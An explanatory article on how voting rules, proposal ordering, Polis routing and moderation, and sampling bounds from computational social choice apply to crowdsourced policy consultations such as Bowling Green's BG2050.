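# Using Voting Rules to Crowdsource Policy and Law from Thousands of Citizens

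## What a voting rule does in a public consultation

In a crowdsourced consultation, a government asks the public for ideas about a law or policy, usually through a website, and lets people vote on one another's ideas. Cities and ministries began running these consultations in the early 2010s. New York held one for its sustainability plan in 2010, Finland for a law on off-road traffic in 2013, and France for a bill on digital rights in 2015. The ministry, city or organization in charge is the convener, and anyone who submits an idea or votes is a participant. A proposal is anything participants vote on, from a finished legal amendment to a one-line request for a year-round farmers' market.

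On the busiest platforms, a single question draws hundreds, thousands or even tens of thousands of proposals (Janssens and Van De Putte, *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, 2026), too many for any official to weigh one by one. A voting rule is a fixed procedure that turns participants' votes into a winner, a ranking or a selected set. Ties aside, anyone who applies the same rule to the same votes gets the same result. Computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science, studies these rules along with the computing, data and questions to participants that they require.

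### From a question to a decision

A recent consultation in Kentucky shows the usual order of events. Warren County, which contains the city of Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents, expects 233,000 by 2050, and wanted a 25-year plan. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, according to Apolitical, it asked residents a broad question, "What could BG be?" Participants submitted proposals on Polis, open-source software in which people vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's short statements. Moderators screened the proposals. *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) reports about 5,500 submissions as of early March, of which moderators had accepted nearly 3,500. Most of the rest repeated earlier proposals. By the close, nearly 8,000 participants had cast more than a million votes on 3,940 proposals.

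Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the Gemini language model, then sorted the proposals by theme and measured how much agreement each had. The public report covered 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Eight volunteer groups, on subjects such as housing and public health, considered it alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations. The firm InnoEngine and a steering committee merged these, and the county's governing body received nine priority initiatives on 30 April 2026. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes the process.

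The volunteers chose those nine using their own judgment rather than a voting rule, though they could see which proposals were popular. The nine may well match what participants wanted, but a resident who doubts it cannot recompute the list from the million votes.

Other conveners have given vote counts a larger role. In Madrid, a proposal that won the support of 1% of citizens went to a binding public poll; participants posted 27,309 proposals there between 2015 and 2019. In one neighbourhood of The Hague, the number of "likes" decides which items reach the neighbourhood council. The French government posted its draft digital bill online from 26 September to 18 October 2015, according to the bill's preamble. It promised written replies to the proposals with the most votes, which committed it to more than 200 replies. Lemaire and de Bodman (2019), in *Can digital technology save representative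 democracy?*, count 8,490 contributions, 147,549 votes and 90 changes to the text. Their account is sympathetic, since Axelle Lemaire was the state secretary behind the bill, but they admit that the government rejected some of the best-supported proposals, including one to give free software priority in public administration.

On the platforms Decidim and Parta, participants make submissions first and vote later, while on Go Vocal, Your Priorities and LiquidFeedback they do both at the same time, as they did in Bowling Green. When a city uses Decidim to let residents divide up a budget, civil servants may check the cost and feasibility of projects between two rounds of voting.

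### How it differs from a referendum and from a poll

In a public consultation, participants write the options and keep adding to them while the voting goes on. In a referendum, officials or petitioners write the question before anyone votes, and voters accept or reject it. In an opinion poll, the pollster writes both the questions and the possible answers. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, regard the participants' ongoing writing of options as what distinguishes consultations from ordinary voting problems, because a method has to explore possible proposals and collect opinions about them at the same time.

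New York's exercise shows how much a consultation can gain by letting participants add proposals. The mayor's office used a wiki survey, a website on which people see two proposals at a time, choose the better one, and may add their own. Traditional surveys quantify opinion well but tend to be closed to new information, according to a Princeton University (2015) account of the method. Over about four months, 1,436 respondents gave 31,893 responses and added 464 ideas to the office's own list. Eight of the ten top-scoring ideas came from participants, according to Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys*.

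France's consultation was closer to a referendum because officials had already drafted the articles. Participants could amend them or add new ones, but Lemaire and de Bodman concede that most stayed roughly within the scope of the draft.

In an election every voter has the complete list of candidates, but in an open consultation new proposals can arrive while people are voting. In Bowling Green the average participant cast at least 125 votes, covering about 3% of the proposals, and someone voting in February could not vote on a proposal that arrived in March. Any voting rule for a consultation therefore has to work from ballots that are almost entirely blank. Participants also select themselves, whereas a pollster chooses whom to ask.

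### Three kinds of vote

An approval vote is a yes or no on one proposal. A "like" allows only the yes, and a Polis vote adds the option to pass. Approval votes are quick, and participants can cast them on any part of a long list. But they don't show which of two approved proposals a person prefers, and where people draw the line between yes and no depends on what else is on the list. Théo Delemazure and Jérôme Lang tested this at a research seminar by asking fellow researchers to choose desserts from lists of six and twelve. People lowered their bar for approving a dessert when the list was shorter. *Societal Impact of Computational Social Choice*, by the seminar's organizers Lackner, Mattei and colleagues, describes this short pilot. The seminar had 41 attendees, and Delemazure and Lang want to repeat the experiment with more people.

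In a pairwise comparison, the participant sees two proposals and picks the better one. Participants don't have to decide how good a proposal must be to deserve approval, but those who dislike both have no way to say so. The number of possible pairs, m(m − 1)/2 for m proposals, also grows quickly, from 3 for three proposals to 105 for fifteen and about 7.8 million for Bowling Green's 3,940.

A ranking orders several proposals from most to least liked. A ranking of five proposals implies ten pairwise comparisons, one for each pair. Ranking a long list in full is impractical, so conveners who use this format ask participants to rank a few proposals at a time.

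A convener can calculate a result from these votes in more than one way. Approval voting, the simplest rule, adds up each proposal's yes votes and puts the proposal with the most on top. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, scores each proposal by the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all participants. If each participant ranks m proposals, giving m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last produces the same score, because a proposal beats every proposal ranked below it.

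Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, used a different test. A Condorcet winner is a proposal that would beat every other proposal in a two-way majority vote. Such a proposal has an obvious claim to win, but there may not be one.

### Three proposals and one hundred participants

*Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example in which the two ideas give different results. One hundred participants rank proposals A, B and C. Each row of the table shows how many participants prefer the row's proposal to each of the others, and the sum of the row is that proposal's Borda score.

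| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52 | 45 | 97 |
| B | 48 | – | 64 | 112 |
| C | 55 | 36 | – | 91 |

B wins the Borda count comfortably, but there is no Condorcet winner, because A beats B by 52 to 48, B beats C by 64 to 36, and C beats A by 55 to 45. Whichever proposal the convener announces, a majority prefers one of the others to it.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each participant ranks the proposals consistently. The totals in the example would result if 16 people ranked the proposals A > B > C, 29 ranked them B > A > C, 19 ranked them B > C > A, and 36 ranked them C > A > B. The same rankings also show how much approval voting depends on the threshold. If everyone approves only their favourite, B wins with 48 votes, followed by C with 36 and A with 16. If everyone approves their top two, A wins with 81, followed by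 B with 64 and C with 55.

There is a good case for B. It loses narrowly to A and beats C by a wide margin, and if three of the 52 people who prefer A to B changed their minds, B would be the Condorcet winner as well. But B's victory depends on C. If C were removed, A would win. This is awkward in a consultation, where anyone can add a proposal at any time and moderators remove proposals.

The rules can disagree even when a Condorcet winner exists. Flanigan and Volić construct an election with eleven voters and four candidates:

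| Voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B, D |
| 1 | A, C, D, B |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |
| 5 | B, D, A, C |

A is the Condorcet winner, beating B and D by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4 head to head. B wins the Borda count with 20 points to A's 19. C wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. The argument over who should win in such cases began with Borda and Condorcet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* finds good arguments on each side. No rule is perfect either, since the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.

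Flanigan and Volić report that instant runoff and Condorcet methods choose the same winner more than 99% of the time in a database of about 3,000 ranked elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia. The Borda count does noticeably worse on many measures. Condorcet winners were also common in the Finnish law reform, where Lee and colleagues found one in 38 of 41 topics. The largest Finnish topic had fifteen proposals, and elections have few candidates, whom voters know fairly well. The results are therefore reassuring for short lists, but not much of a guide when there are thousands of proposals and each participant has seen only a small fraction of them.

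The website *Together, we'll build the BG of 2050* offers a real case with more options. It lets visitors apply 17 selection rules to the votes from a smaller Polis conversation about Bowling Green, which had 371 proposals. It reports two figures for each resulting shortlist, the small set of proposals that goes forward. Popularity is the total number of approvals the listed proposals received, and inclusion is the share of participants who approved at least one of them. Approval voting always gives the highest possible popularity because it picks the proposals with the most approvals, but it can fill the list with several favourites of the same people and so lower inclusion. A convener who wants the list to include something each participant approved has a reason to use another rule.

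### A field with few finished buildings

Computational social choice grew out of social choice theory, which took shape in the mid-twentieth century and studies which conditions a voting rule can satisfy. Computer scientists also began to study how long a machine needs to find the winner, how many questions people must answer, and how easily somebody can rig the result. In *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*, a report on a 2015 workshop, Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) thought the field especially promising for online democracy because group decisions on the internet raise these problems of scale.

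The practical record is thin compared with that promise. In *Computational Social Choice*, Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), ten researchers in the field, credit it with remarkable progress on theory over 25 years. But they judge that designing, building and testing systems for actual use makes up "only a very small fraction" of its work. They call for more of this work, which they call research and development, and do not count publishing code or running simulations as enough to qualify. In their view, a project should start with a concrete problem that somebody has, go through design, implementation and testing, and ideally end in use.

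People who campaign for more applied work have a motive to stress the shortage of it, but their list of successes supports their claim. The list includes software that draws fair lotteries for citizens' assemblies, a voting system for a blockchain, conference timetables, and the allocation of classrooms. It has no consultation on the text of a law. The entry closest to a consultation is participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on which to fund from a fixed public budget.

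Part of their explanation is that researchers get more credit for theorems than for working websites. The other part is that anyone can improvise a procedure for a group decision, so few conveners think to ask a specialist, and they have little reason to replace a procedure that seems to work. Janssens and Van De Putte found the same habit when they surveyed how platforms order proposals on the screen. The choice is often ad hoc, and platforms rarely justify it.

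Anyone who runs or judges a consultation therefore needs answers to three questions. Can the rules work when there are millions of possible pairs of proposals and each participant will answer perhaps a hundred questions? What can distort the result or keep it from being used, including the order in which proposals appear, organized groups that try to tilt the count, and officials who would rather not be bound by it? And should the result have any authority over lawmakers, given that the participants were self-selected and another defensible rule might have produced a different winner?

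## Collecting proposals and deciding which ones each participant sees

Participants can vote only on the proposals they see, and few will read hundreds. Janssens and Van De Putte looked up 19 consultations on four platforms and found a median of 628 proposals, with a range from about 80 to 18,859. They took the cases from the platforms' own websites, which probably favour busy consultations, but even 80 proposals is more than most visitors will read. Most people who use a search engine never look past the first page of results. Nobody has run systematic experiments on the order of proposals in consultations, but if participants behave like web searchers, the order largely determines which proposals get any votes.

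*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026), an inventory of the problems that consultation software has to solve, distinguishes between showing everybody the same list of proposals and picking different proposals for each participant. Either way, the designers need a goal, such as giving rarely seen proposals a chance to rise. Grossi considers even the exact definition of such goals an open research question, so platforms have had to choose without an answer.

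### One list for everybody

Adhocracy+ and Your Priorities list the newest proposals first by default, so each proposal sinks as others arrive. This rewards people for reposting the same proposal every other day or waiting until just before the deadline. Listing the oldest first keeps late proposals at the bottom, which rewards posting the moment the call opens. Both orders put people who post halfway through at a disadvantage, although being able to take part at any time is one of the main reasons for holding a consultation online.

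Six of the eight platforms that Janssens and Van De Putte examined let participants sort proposals by number of approvals, as social media do. In their example, 45 of 100 participants approve ten of the 30 proposals, another 35 approve a different ten, and the remaining 20 approve the last ten. Sorting by approvals gives the first ten places to the proposals of the group of 45, although it is not a majority, and puts those of the group of 20 in places 21 to 30. People who read only the top few proposals never see the smaller groups' ideas.

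The same approvals can produce other lists. A proportional order gives groups places according to their size, so the group of 20 gets the fifth place. An order that maximizes coverage tries to put something each participant approves near the top, so all three groups appear in the first three places. Janssens and Van De Putte prefer coverage while discussion is still going on, because a minority then needs to be heard more than it needs its exact share of the list. LiquidFeedback switched to a proportional order after its developers had problems with sorting by approvals. Revel, Milli and colleagues found in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) that a related guarantee brought more viewpoints into a ranking of comments without lowering its quality.

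Approval counts also depend on how many people saw a proposal. Suppose 100 of the 400 people who saw one proposal approved it, and 30 of the 40 who saw another approved it. The first ranks higher by approval count, even though it has 25% support and the second has 75%. Its higher rank then brings it more readers. Dividing approvals by views would help, but the platform would need to know who read a proposal and who only scrolled past it. Janssens and Van De Putte leave that as an open problem.

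A random order removes the advantages of timing and of large groups, but it also leaves participants no way to move a good proposal up the list, and the first twenty proposals a participant sees may have almost no support. When there are many proposals and few participants, chance also makes the number of readers uneven. If 332 participants each read 30 of 628 proposals, in separate random orders, a proposal gets about 16 readers on average, but some will get 8 and others 24.

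"Random" order also works differently from platform to platform. Go Vocal shuffles the list once a day for everyone, so all of that day's visitors see the same proposals at the top. Parta reshuffles every time a participant opens the list. Decidim, which defaults to random order while participants are evaluating proposals, keeps one order per browser session.

### A different selection for each participant

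Routing is a platform's decision about which proposals each participant sees, and in what order. All Our Ideas, the website behind New York's wiki survey, uses simple routing. It shows participants random pairs of proposals for as long as they want to continue, and they can click "I can't decide" instead of choosing one. The Citizens Foundation, the Icelandic organization that now runs the site, counts 30,957 surveys and about 69 million votes since 2010.

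Salganik and Levy (2015) give two advantages of this design in *Wiki Surveys*. Participants can't choose their pairs, so anyone who wants to promote a favourite proposal has to answer a great many questions before it comes up. Running totals appear on a separate page, which makes people less likely to follow the crowd.

Their two cases also show that a convener who screens too strictly can lose strong proposals, since most of the winners come from participants. New York began with 25 proposals of its own and accepted 244 from participants, a little over half of those submitted. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asked about education policy in the same year. It began with 60 proposals and accepted 231 of the 534 that participants submitted, and participants had written seven of the final top ten. In both surveys, participants' proposals scored lower on average than officials'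 proposals. But the participants' proposals were far more numerous and their scores varied more, so the best of them beat nearly everything the officials had written.

Polis also chooses which proposals each participant sees, but it shows them one at a time and is much more likely to show some than others. Its developers explain the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). The broadest evidence on how conveners have used the platform comes from *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026). Gelauff searched the web for public Polis data files, found usable ones for 271 conversations, and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 participants, a clear voting period and no doubts about the data.

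The median conversation among the 119 had 332 participants, 128 proposals and 32.5 votes per participant, and ran for 11 days. The largest, held in 2018 by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, had about 33,400 participants and two million votes. Polis has no central register of conversations, and one Slovak organization ran 22 of the 119, so Gelauff's percentages may not hold for Polis in general.

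### Submission and moderation in Polis

Before opening a conversation, the convener writes some seed proposals so that the first participants have something to vote on. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 23 seeds, and one convener wrote 142. In the median conversation, seeds made up about 18% of all proposals by the end. Participants can add their own proposals of up to 140 characters.

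Majorities agreed with 70% of the opening seed proposals, compared with 84% of the proposals that participants wrote and moderators approved. This doesn't prove that participants write better proposals, because conveners may seed contentious ones on purpose and moderators have already screened what participants submitted.

Polis also counts each author as agreeing with their own proposal, without asking them. Gelauff tested this assumption by predicting authors' opinions from their other votes, and found that authors were predicted to disagree with 18.5% of the proposals that had enough data. Some of those predictions are surely wrong, but people do sometimes submit a view to see how others react.

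New proposals then go to a moderator. Under strict moderation, the default, nobody else sees a proposal until the moderator accepts it. Under permissive moderation, everyone can see it immediately and the moderator can remove it later. Gelauff could determine the moderation policy for 115 conversations, 59 of which were strict. In the 112 conversations Gelauff could classify by type, moderators rejected about 45% of the 37,366 proposals participants submitted. A few large conversations account for much of that figure, and the typical convener rejected a much smaller share.

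The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, guidance from the nonprofit behind Polis, advises conveners to reject spam, duplicates and proposals that contain more than one idea. A meaningless proposal shown to thousands of people uses up thousands of votes, and a vote on a proposal that combines two ideas doesn't show which one the participant liked.

But moderators have to judge what counts as a duplicate. In the guidance's example, a moderator who has accepted "We need better traffic management" should reject "Traffic management has been really bad". The first asks for action and the second is a complaint, and somebody could easily agree with only one. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* also rules out factual claims that are hard to verify. That keeps out rumours, but it can also keep out a resident's report of something officials haven't measured.

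To test whether moderators remove proposals they dislike, Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected proposals, each with at least ten votes from other people before its removal, with surviving proposals from the same conversations. Agreement with the rejected proposals was 9.3 percentage points lower, mostly because people passed on them more often, with no clear increase in disagreement. That fits moderators who mostly remove confusing or irrelevant proposals. The test can't cover proposals that a strict moderator rejected before anybody voted, where bias would be hardest to detect. Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator has accepted or rejected their proposal.

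Moderation also determines how much of the conversation each person can get through. Gelauff found two types of conversation. In 48 conversations, participants tended to vote on nearly every proposal, and the median participant covered 93% of them. In 64 others, the median participant covered only 15%, but the median number of proposals was 208 instead of 85. People in the shorter conversations cast slightly more votes in their first visit (33 against 27), although first visits lasted just under four minutes in both types. They may have kept going because they could see they were close to finishing, but conveners chose the type themselves, so other differences between the conversations could explain the extra votes.

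Early proposals still collect more votes, as Small and colleagues acknowledge, and about nine in ten participants never return for a second session to vote on later ones.

### The routing formula

Each time a participant is ready for another proposal, Polis gives every remaining one a weight and draws at random in proportion to the weights. Let S be the number of votes a proposal has received so far, A the number of agrees and P the number of passes. Polis first computes smoothed rates of agreement and passing:

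a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)  and  p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set both rates to one half for a proposal with no votes, and prevent them from ever reaching zero. The weight is then

weight = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

The first factor favours proposals that people agree with, and the second penalizes those they pass on. E, which the developers call extremity, is larger for proposals that divide participants into camps. The last factor is a bonus for new proposals, which starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes and 1.125 after thirty. Squaring the product exaggerates the differences between proposals.

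The table gives the weights for E = 0. A proposal that divides people has a higher E, so its real weight would be higher than the table shows for an even split.

| Votes so far | Weight after 10 votes | Weight after 30 votes |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 6.35 | 1.11 |
| Half agree, half disagree | 1.89 | 0.30 |
| All disagree | 0.053 | 0.0012 |
| All pass | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |

A proposal with no votes has a weight of 5.06. If a participant has three proposals left, the next one shown has a 44% chance of being the one with no votes, a 55% chance of being the one with ten agrees, and about a 0.5% chance of being the one with ten disagrees.

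After ten votes each, a proposal that everyone supports has a smoothed agreement rate of 11/12, and one that everyone rejects has a rate of 1/12. Squaring the rates makes the first proposal's weight 121 times the second's. After thirty votes each, the rates are 31/32 and 1/32, and the first weight is 961 times the second.

This is efficient for a convener looking for common ground, because participants don't waste time on proposals nobody wants. It is worse for minorities and for learning how strongly people reject a proposal. If two proposals have equal extremity (E) and thirty voters each, one with 80% support gets nearly 13 times the weight of one with 20% support. A proposal that sharply divides the public can make up some of the difference through a higher E.

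The first few voters also have a lot of influence. If E is zero and the first three voters all pass on a proposal, its weight falls to about one-eightieth of its starting value. Passes may mean that a proposal is badly written, but The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a debate over whether people also pass on expert proposals because of the technical language. Participants might therefore stop seeing an accurate but technical amendment to a bill. The weight never reaches zero, so any accepted proposal can still come up, but in a conversation of ordinary size it may not.

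People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* presents the published formula as a good example for other platforms and quotes the Polis founder, Colin Megill: "We will know exactly what gets recommended". But Gelauff found that between March 2025 and July 2026 a programming fault made the software depart from this formula and give all proposals equal weight, as Polis had done by design before 2018. The fault may have affected the last days of Bowling Green's consultation, which ended on 17 March 2025.

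Equal weights aren't necessarily worse, and some conveners might prefer them. But those who ran Polis during this period and told the public that it favoured new or widely supported proposals were unknowingly wrong. Publishing a formula is of limited use unless someone also checks what the software does, and Gelauff found this fault by reading code that was open to anyone.

### From votes to opinion groups

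Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each proposal. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty, and Polis fills each one with the average vote on that proposal. If three people agreed and one disagreed, everyone who hasn't voted on the proposal gets 0.5. In a conversation as large as Bowling Green's, nearly the whole table would be these averages.

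Grossi finds this step crude, and questionable on democratic grounds because it attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Polis reduces this problem by leaving out participants who cast fewer than seven votes, unless they had voted on everything available. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, this rule and moderation together reduced nearly 2,000 participants to 1,238.

The software then maps participants along the two directions in which their votes differ most, which it finds with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. People with few votes have rows made up mostly of averages, so they would all land near the centre. Polis corrects for this by multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of C/c, where C is the number of proposals and c is the number on which the person voted. Someone who has voted on 25 out of 100 proposals therefore moves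 twice as far out. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is somewhat ad hoc and that routing violates its assumptions, because participants tend to see the most divisive proposals first.

Finally, Polis sorts nearby people into two to five groups, choosing the number that gives the clearest separation. Since it never tries a single group, it will divide even a public that mostly agrees. It recalculates as votes come in, starting from the previous result, and changes the number of groups only after the new number has come out best four times in a row. This keeps the groups on participants' screens steady, but the final groups then depend on the order in which the votes arrived.

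Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 conversations from the final votes alone, using the same limits. The number changed in 42 of them, going up in 33 and down in 9. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better. Gelauff also could not reproduce the reported group memberships from the public files. Yet press coverage and official reports often present the number of groups as a finding about the public.

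The number of groups can also change which proposals rank highest. Polis ranks proposals for common ground by multiplying the agreement rates of all the groups. Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of another agree with proposal X, while 88% and 80% agree with proposal Y. X wins with 0.72 against 0.70. The software then splits the second group in half, and X has 100% support in one half and 60% in the other, while Y has 80% in both. No votes have changed, but X drops to 0.54 and Y wins with 0.56.

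### What a convener should publish

Participants need some of this information before the consultation opens, while they can still object or plan around it. The convener should state the default order of the list, or the routing formula and software version, and label the seed proposals as its own. It should also state whether moderation is strict, who does it and what counts as a duplicate. If submissions will close before voting does, as the Computational Democracy Project recommends for conversations that last several weeks, participants should know the date so they can return to vote on late proposals.

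After the process closes, the convener should release the anonymous votes and all the proposals, including the rejected ones with the reason for each rejection. Polis can export most of this, but its files don't show when a moderator made each decision or which proposals each participant saw. Gelauff wants platforms to start recording such details. Until they do, conveners can keep their own log of moderation decisions and changes to the settings.

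Any published ranking should give the number of votes next to the percentage, because 90% agreement among ten people is much weaker evidence than 90% among a thousand. A convener who reports opinion groups should recalculate them from the final votes and publish both sets of groups if they differ.

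## How many questions each participant has to answer

The average participant in Bowling Green voted on about 3% of the proposals. Whether 3% is enough depends on the voting rule, because some rules need far more answers than others to produce a winner. Participants' time is usually a much tighter limit than computing time.

Suppose 10,000 participants each rank 200 proposals. Computing the Borda count means adding up two million scores, and counting how many participants prefer each proposal to each other proposal takes about 199 million simple steps. A laptop can do either in seconds. Each participant, though, has to choose among 200! possible orders. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so at best it halves the number of orders that remain possible. Identifying one participant's order therefore takes at least log₂(200!), or about 1,245, comparisons. At ten seconds each, that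 is nearly three and a half hours per person.

De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, consider how much voters have to answer more relevant in practice than how much computation is needed. Voters who face too many questions may give up or answer carelessly.

A few rules are also hard to compute. Kemeny's rule selects the overall ranking that contradicts participants' pairwise preferences as few times as possible. Finding that ranking is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every input. Trying every order works for ten proposals (3.6 million orders) but not for twenty (2.4 billion billion). Better methods can handle more proposals, but the problem still gets harder as proposals are added. The number of participants hardly matters, because the calculation uses only the table of pairwise totals, which is the same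 size for a hundred people as for ten million. A convener who likes Kemeny's rule can still apply it to a shortlist.

### Lower bounds on asking

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, calculated how many bits participants must send in the worst case under eleven common rules. Let n be the number of participants and m the number of proposals. Plurality, where each person names one favourite, takes on the order of n log m bits, or about 8 per person for 200 proposals. The Borda count takes on the order of nm log m bits, as much as collecting everybody's full ranking. So does Copeland's rule, which scores each proposal by the number of head-to-head majority votes it wins. However the convener orders the questions, the worst case improves by no more than a constant factor.

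The proof uses a fooling set, a collection of vote sets in which any two can be combined into a third that should elect a different proposal. Suppose two vote sets in the collection led to the same record of answers. If the third set takes some participants' votes from the first and the rest from the second, everyone answers as before, so the record is the same and the convener announces the same winner, which is wrong for the combined votes. Each vote set in the collection therefore needs its own record, so a collection of 2^K vote sets requires records of at least K bits.

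Instant runoff requires far fewer answers than Borda. The convener asks everyone for their favourite and, after each elimination, asks only the dropped proposal's supporters for their next choice. When k proposals remain, at most 1/k of participants support the weakest one, so at most that share has to answer again. With 200 proposals, this adds up to fewer than 5.5 answers per participant on average. Conitzer and Sandholm had left open whether another procedure for finding the instant-runoff winner could do much better, and de Panafieu and colleagues proved that none can.

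That is a small number of questions, but each one requires the participant to pick a favourite from a long list. Elimination can also take nearly 200 rounds, and participants have to come back whenever their favourite is eliminated. Few participants on Polis ever return.

If finding the exact winner requires too much information from participants, a convener might settle for a proposal that comes close. Service and Adams (2012), in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, measured closeness by Borda score. They proved that, with n participants and m proposals, any procedure without random choices needs on the order of nm bits to always find a proposal with more than about 71% of the winner's score. The information each participant must give therefore still grows in proportion to the number of proposals.

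They also give a procedure that achieves this rate. Each participant sorts the proposals into equal bands, such as the top tenth, the next tenth and so on, and the convener estimates scores from the bands. Their proof uses 80 bands to come within 5% of the winner's score. Naming a band takes 7 bits per proposal, or 700 bits for 100 proposals, which is more than the 525 bits in a full ranking. The method starts to save effort only with several hundred proposals.

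The lower bound is also loose at realistic sizes. For a guarantee of 95% of the winner's score, the factor in front of nm is only about 0.01, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound shows how the number of questions grows, but a convener with 100 proposals can't use it to calculate a minimum. Service and Adams left procedures that make random choices to future work.

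### Random people and random pairs

Two years later, Lee and colleagues described a method based on random choices. The convener picks a participant and two proposals at random, asks the participant which proposal is better, and gives the winner one point. After N questions, the convener ranks the proposals by points.

Lee and colleagues call a proposal an ε-Borda winner if its Borda score is at least (1 − ε) times the highest score. In the earlier example with one hundred participants, B scored 112 and A 97, so A qualifies only if ε is at least 0.134. An ε-Borda winner could become the true winner if participants reversed at most a fraction ε of the comparisons involving it. Lee and colleagues argue that this tolerance is reasonable because the participants are only part of the public, and the public as a whole might choose a different winner.

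A proposal's true share is the share of all the points it would have if everybody answered every question. An ε-Borda ranking is one that could result from shares that are each within 2ε/m of the true ones, where m is the number of proposals. No proposal's share can exceed 2/m, so the allowed error is a fraction ε of the largest possible share. With 100 proposals and ε = 0.05, the average share is 1%, the largest possible is 2%, and the allowed error is 0.1 percentage points.

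Their theorem gives the number of questions that produces such a ranking with probability at least 1 − δ:

N = (2m/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

The proof has three steps:

1. There are n × m(m − 1)/2 possible questions, one for each participant and pair. A proposal wins exactly as many of them as its Borda score, so the chance that a random question earns it a point equals its true share.
2. A proposal comes up in about 2N/m of the N questions. By the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average, the chance that its share is off by more than 2ε/m is at most 2e^(−ε²N/2m).
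3. The chance that at least one of the m proposals is off by that much is at most m times as large. Setting 2m × e^(−ε²N/2m) equal to δ and solving for N gives the formula.

For 100 proposals with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 80,000 and the second is ln(4,000), about 8.29. The convener therefore needs about 664,000 comparisons, that is, about 664 from each of 1,000 participants or 66 from each of 10,000. The total doesn't depend on the number of participants, just as a poll of a large country needs no bigger sample than a poll of a small one.

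The table applies the formula, with the same ε and δ, to 100 proposals, 628 (the median consultation in Janssens and Van De Putte's sample), and 3,940 (Bowling Green). The second column gives the minimum number of comparisons a participant needs to rank every proposal.

| Proposals | Full ranking | Random pairs, each of 1,000 participants | Random pairs, each of 10,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
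| 100 | 525 | 664 | 66 |
| 628 | 4,940 | 5,090 | 509 |
| 3,940 | 41,400 | 37,700 | 3,770 |

With 1,000 participants, the guarantee requires about as many comparisons per person as a full ranking, however many proposals there are. Lee and colleagues correctly stress that even with as many proposals as participants, each person answers only a number of questions proportional to log m, but the constant is large. With 1,000 of each, the formula gives about 8,480 comparisons per person, against a minimum of 8,530 for a full ranking. At ε = 0.05, the guarantee is useful only with well over a thousand participants.

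The formula covers the worst case, and real votes may require far fewer comparisons. Lee and colleagues' Finnish data suggest that with 100 proposals and 1,000 participants, each participant would make about 19 comparisons instead of 664.

Halving the error tolerance ε quadruples the number of questions, while cutting the chance of failure δ from one in twenty to one in a thousand adds only 47%. A convener who can collect only a limited number of answers is better off accepting a larger ε than a larger δ.

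Lee and colleagues state that the same N also identifies an ε-Borda winner, but their argument doesn't account for errors in two tallies adding up, as when the true winner's comes out slightly low and a rival's slightly high. A later proof in the same paper allows for this by using four times as many comparisons. For 100 proposals that is about 2.65 million, or 265 from each of 10,000 participants. With that many, the proposal with the highest tally is guaranteed to have a score that falls short of the true winner's by at most 5% of the highest possible score.

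The theorem also assumes that the convener picks the participant at random for every question. On All Our Ideas, people answer for as long as they like, so the tally gives more weight to those who stay longest. A convener can avoid this by asking everyone the same number of questions or by giving each person the same total weight. Many participants will still leave early, which is a reason to plan for few answers per person.

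Lee and colleagues suggest ways to ask fewer questions. Adding a point to the winning proposal and subtracting one from the loser halves the number needed. If the convener wants only a winner, not a full ranking, the software can stop asking about proposals that are clearly far behind. They also give a version of the method that accepts new proposals during voting, and report that it adds few questions to the total.

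### Finding a Condorcet winner

The Condorcet version takes more questions because the convener has to find out which proposal wins each two-way contest, and a single answer is weak evidence of that. The convener asks a group of random participants to choose between two random proposals, and gives a point to each proposal that gets at least a fraction (1 − 2ε)/2 of the group's votes. In a close contest, both proposals get a point. After many pairs, the proposal with the most points wins.

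This method's guarantee requires an ε-Condorcet winner, which Lee and colleagues define as a proposal that gets at least (1 − ε) × n/2 votes against at least (1 − ε)(m − 1) of its rivals. If one exists, the method finds a 3ε-Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − δ. If none exists, the method still ranks some proposal first, and the output does not show that the guarantee fails. The condition is weaker than requiring a true Condorcet winner. In the earlier example, the three proposals beat each other in a cycle, but B beat C and got 48 votes against A, where a tie would be 50, so B is a 0.04-Condorcet winner.

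With 100 proposals and ε = 0.05, the method may return a 0.15-Condorcet winner, which needs only 42.5% of the votes against 85 of its 99 rivals. Despite its name, such a winner could lose a majority vote to every rival.

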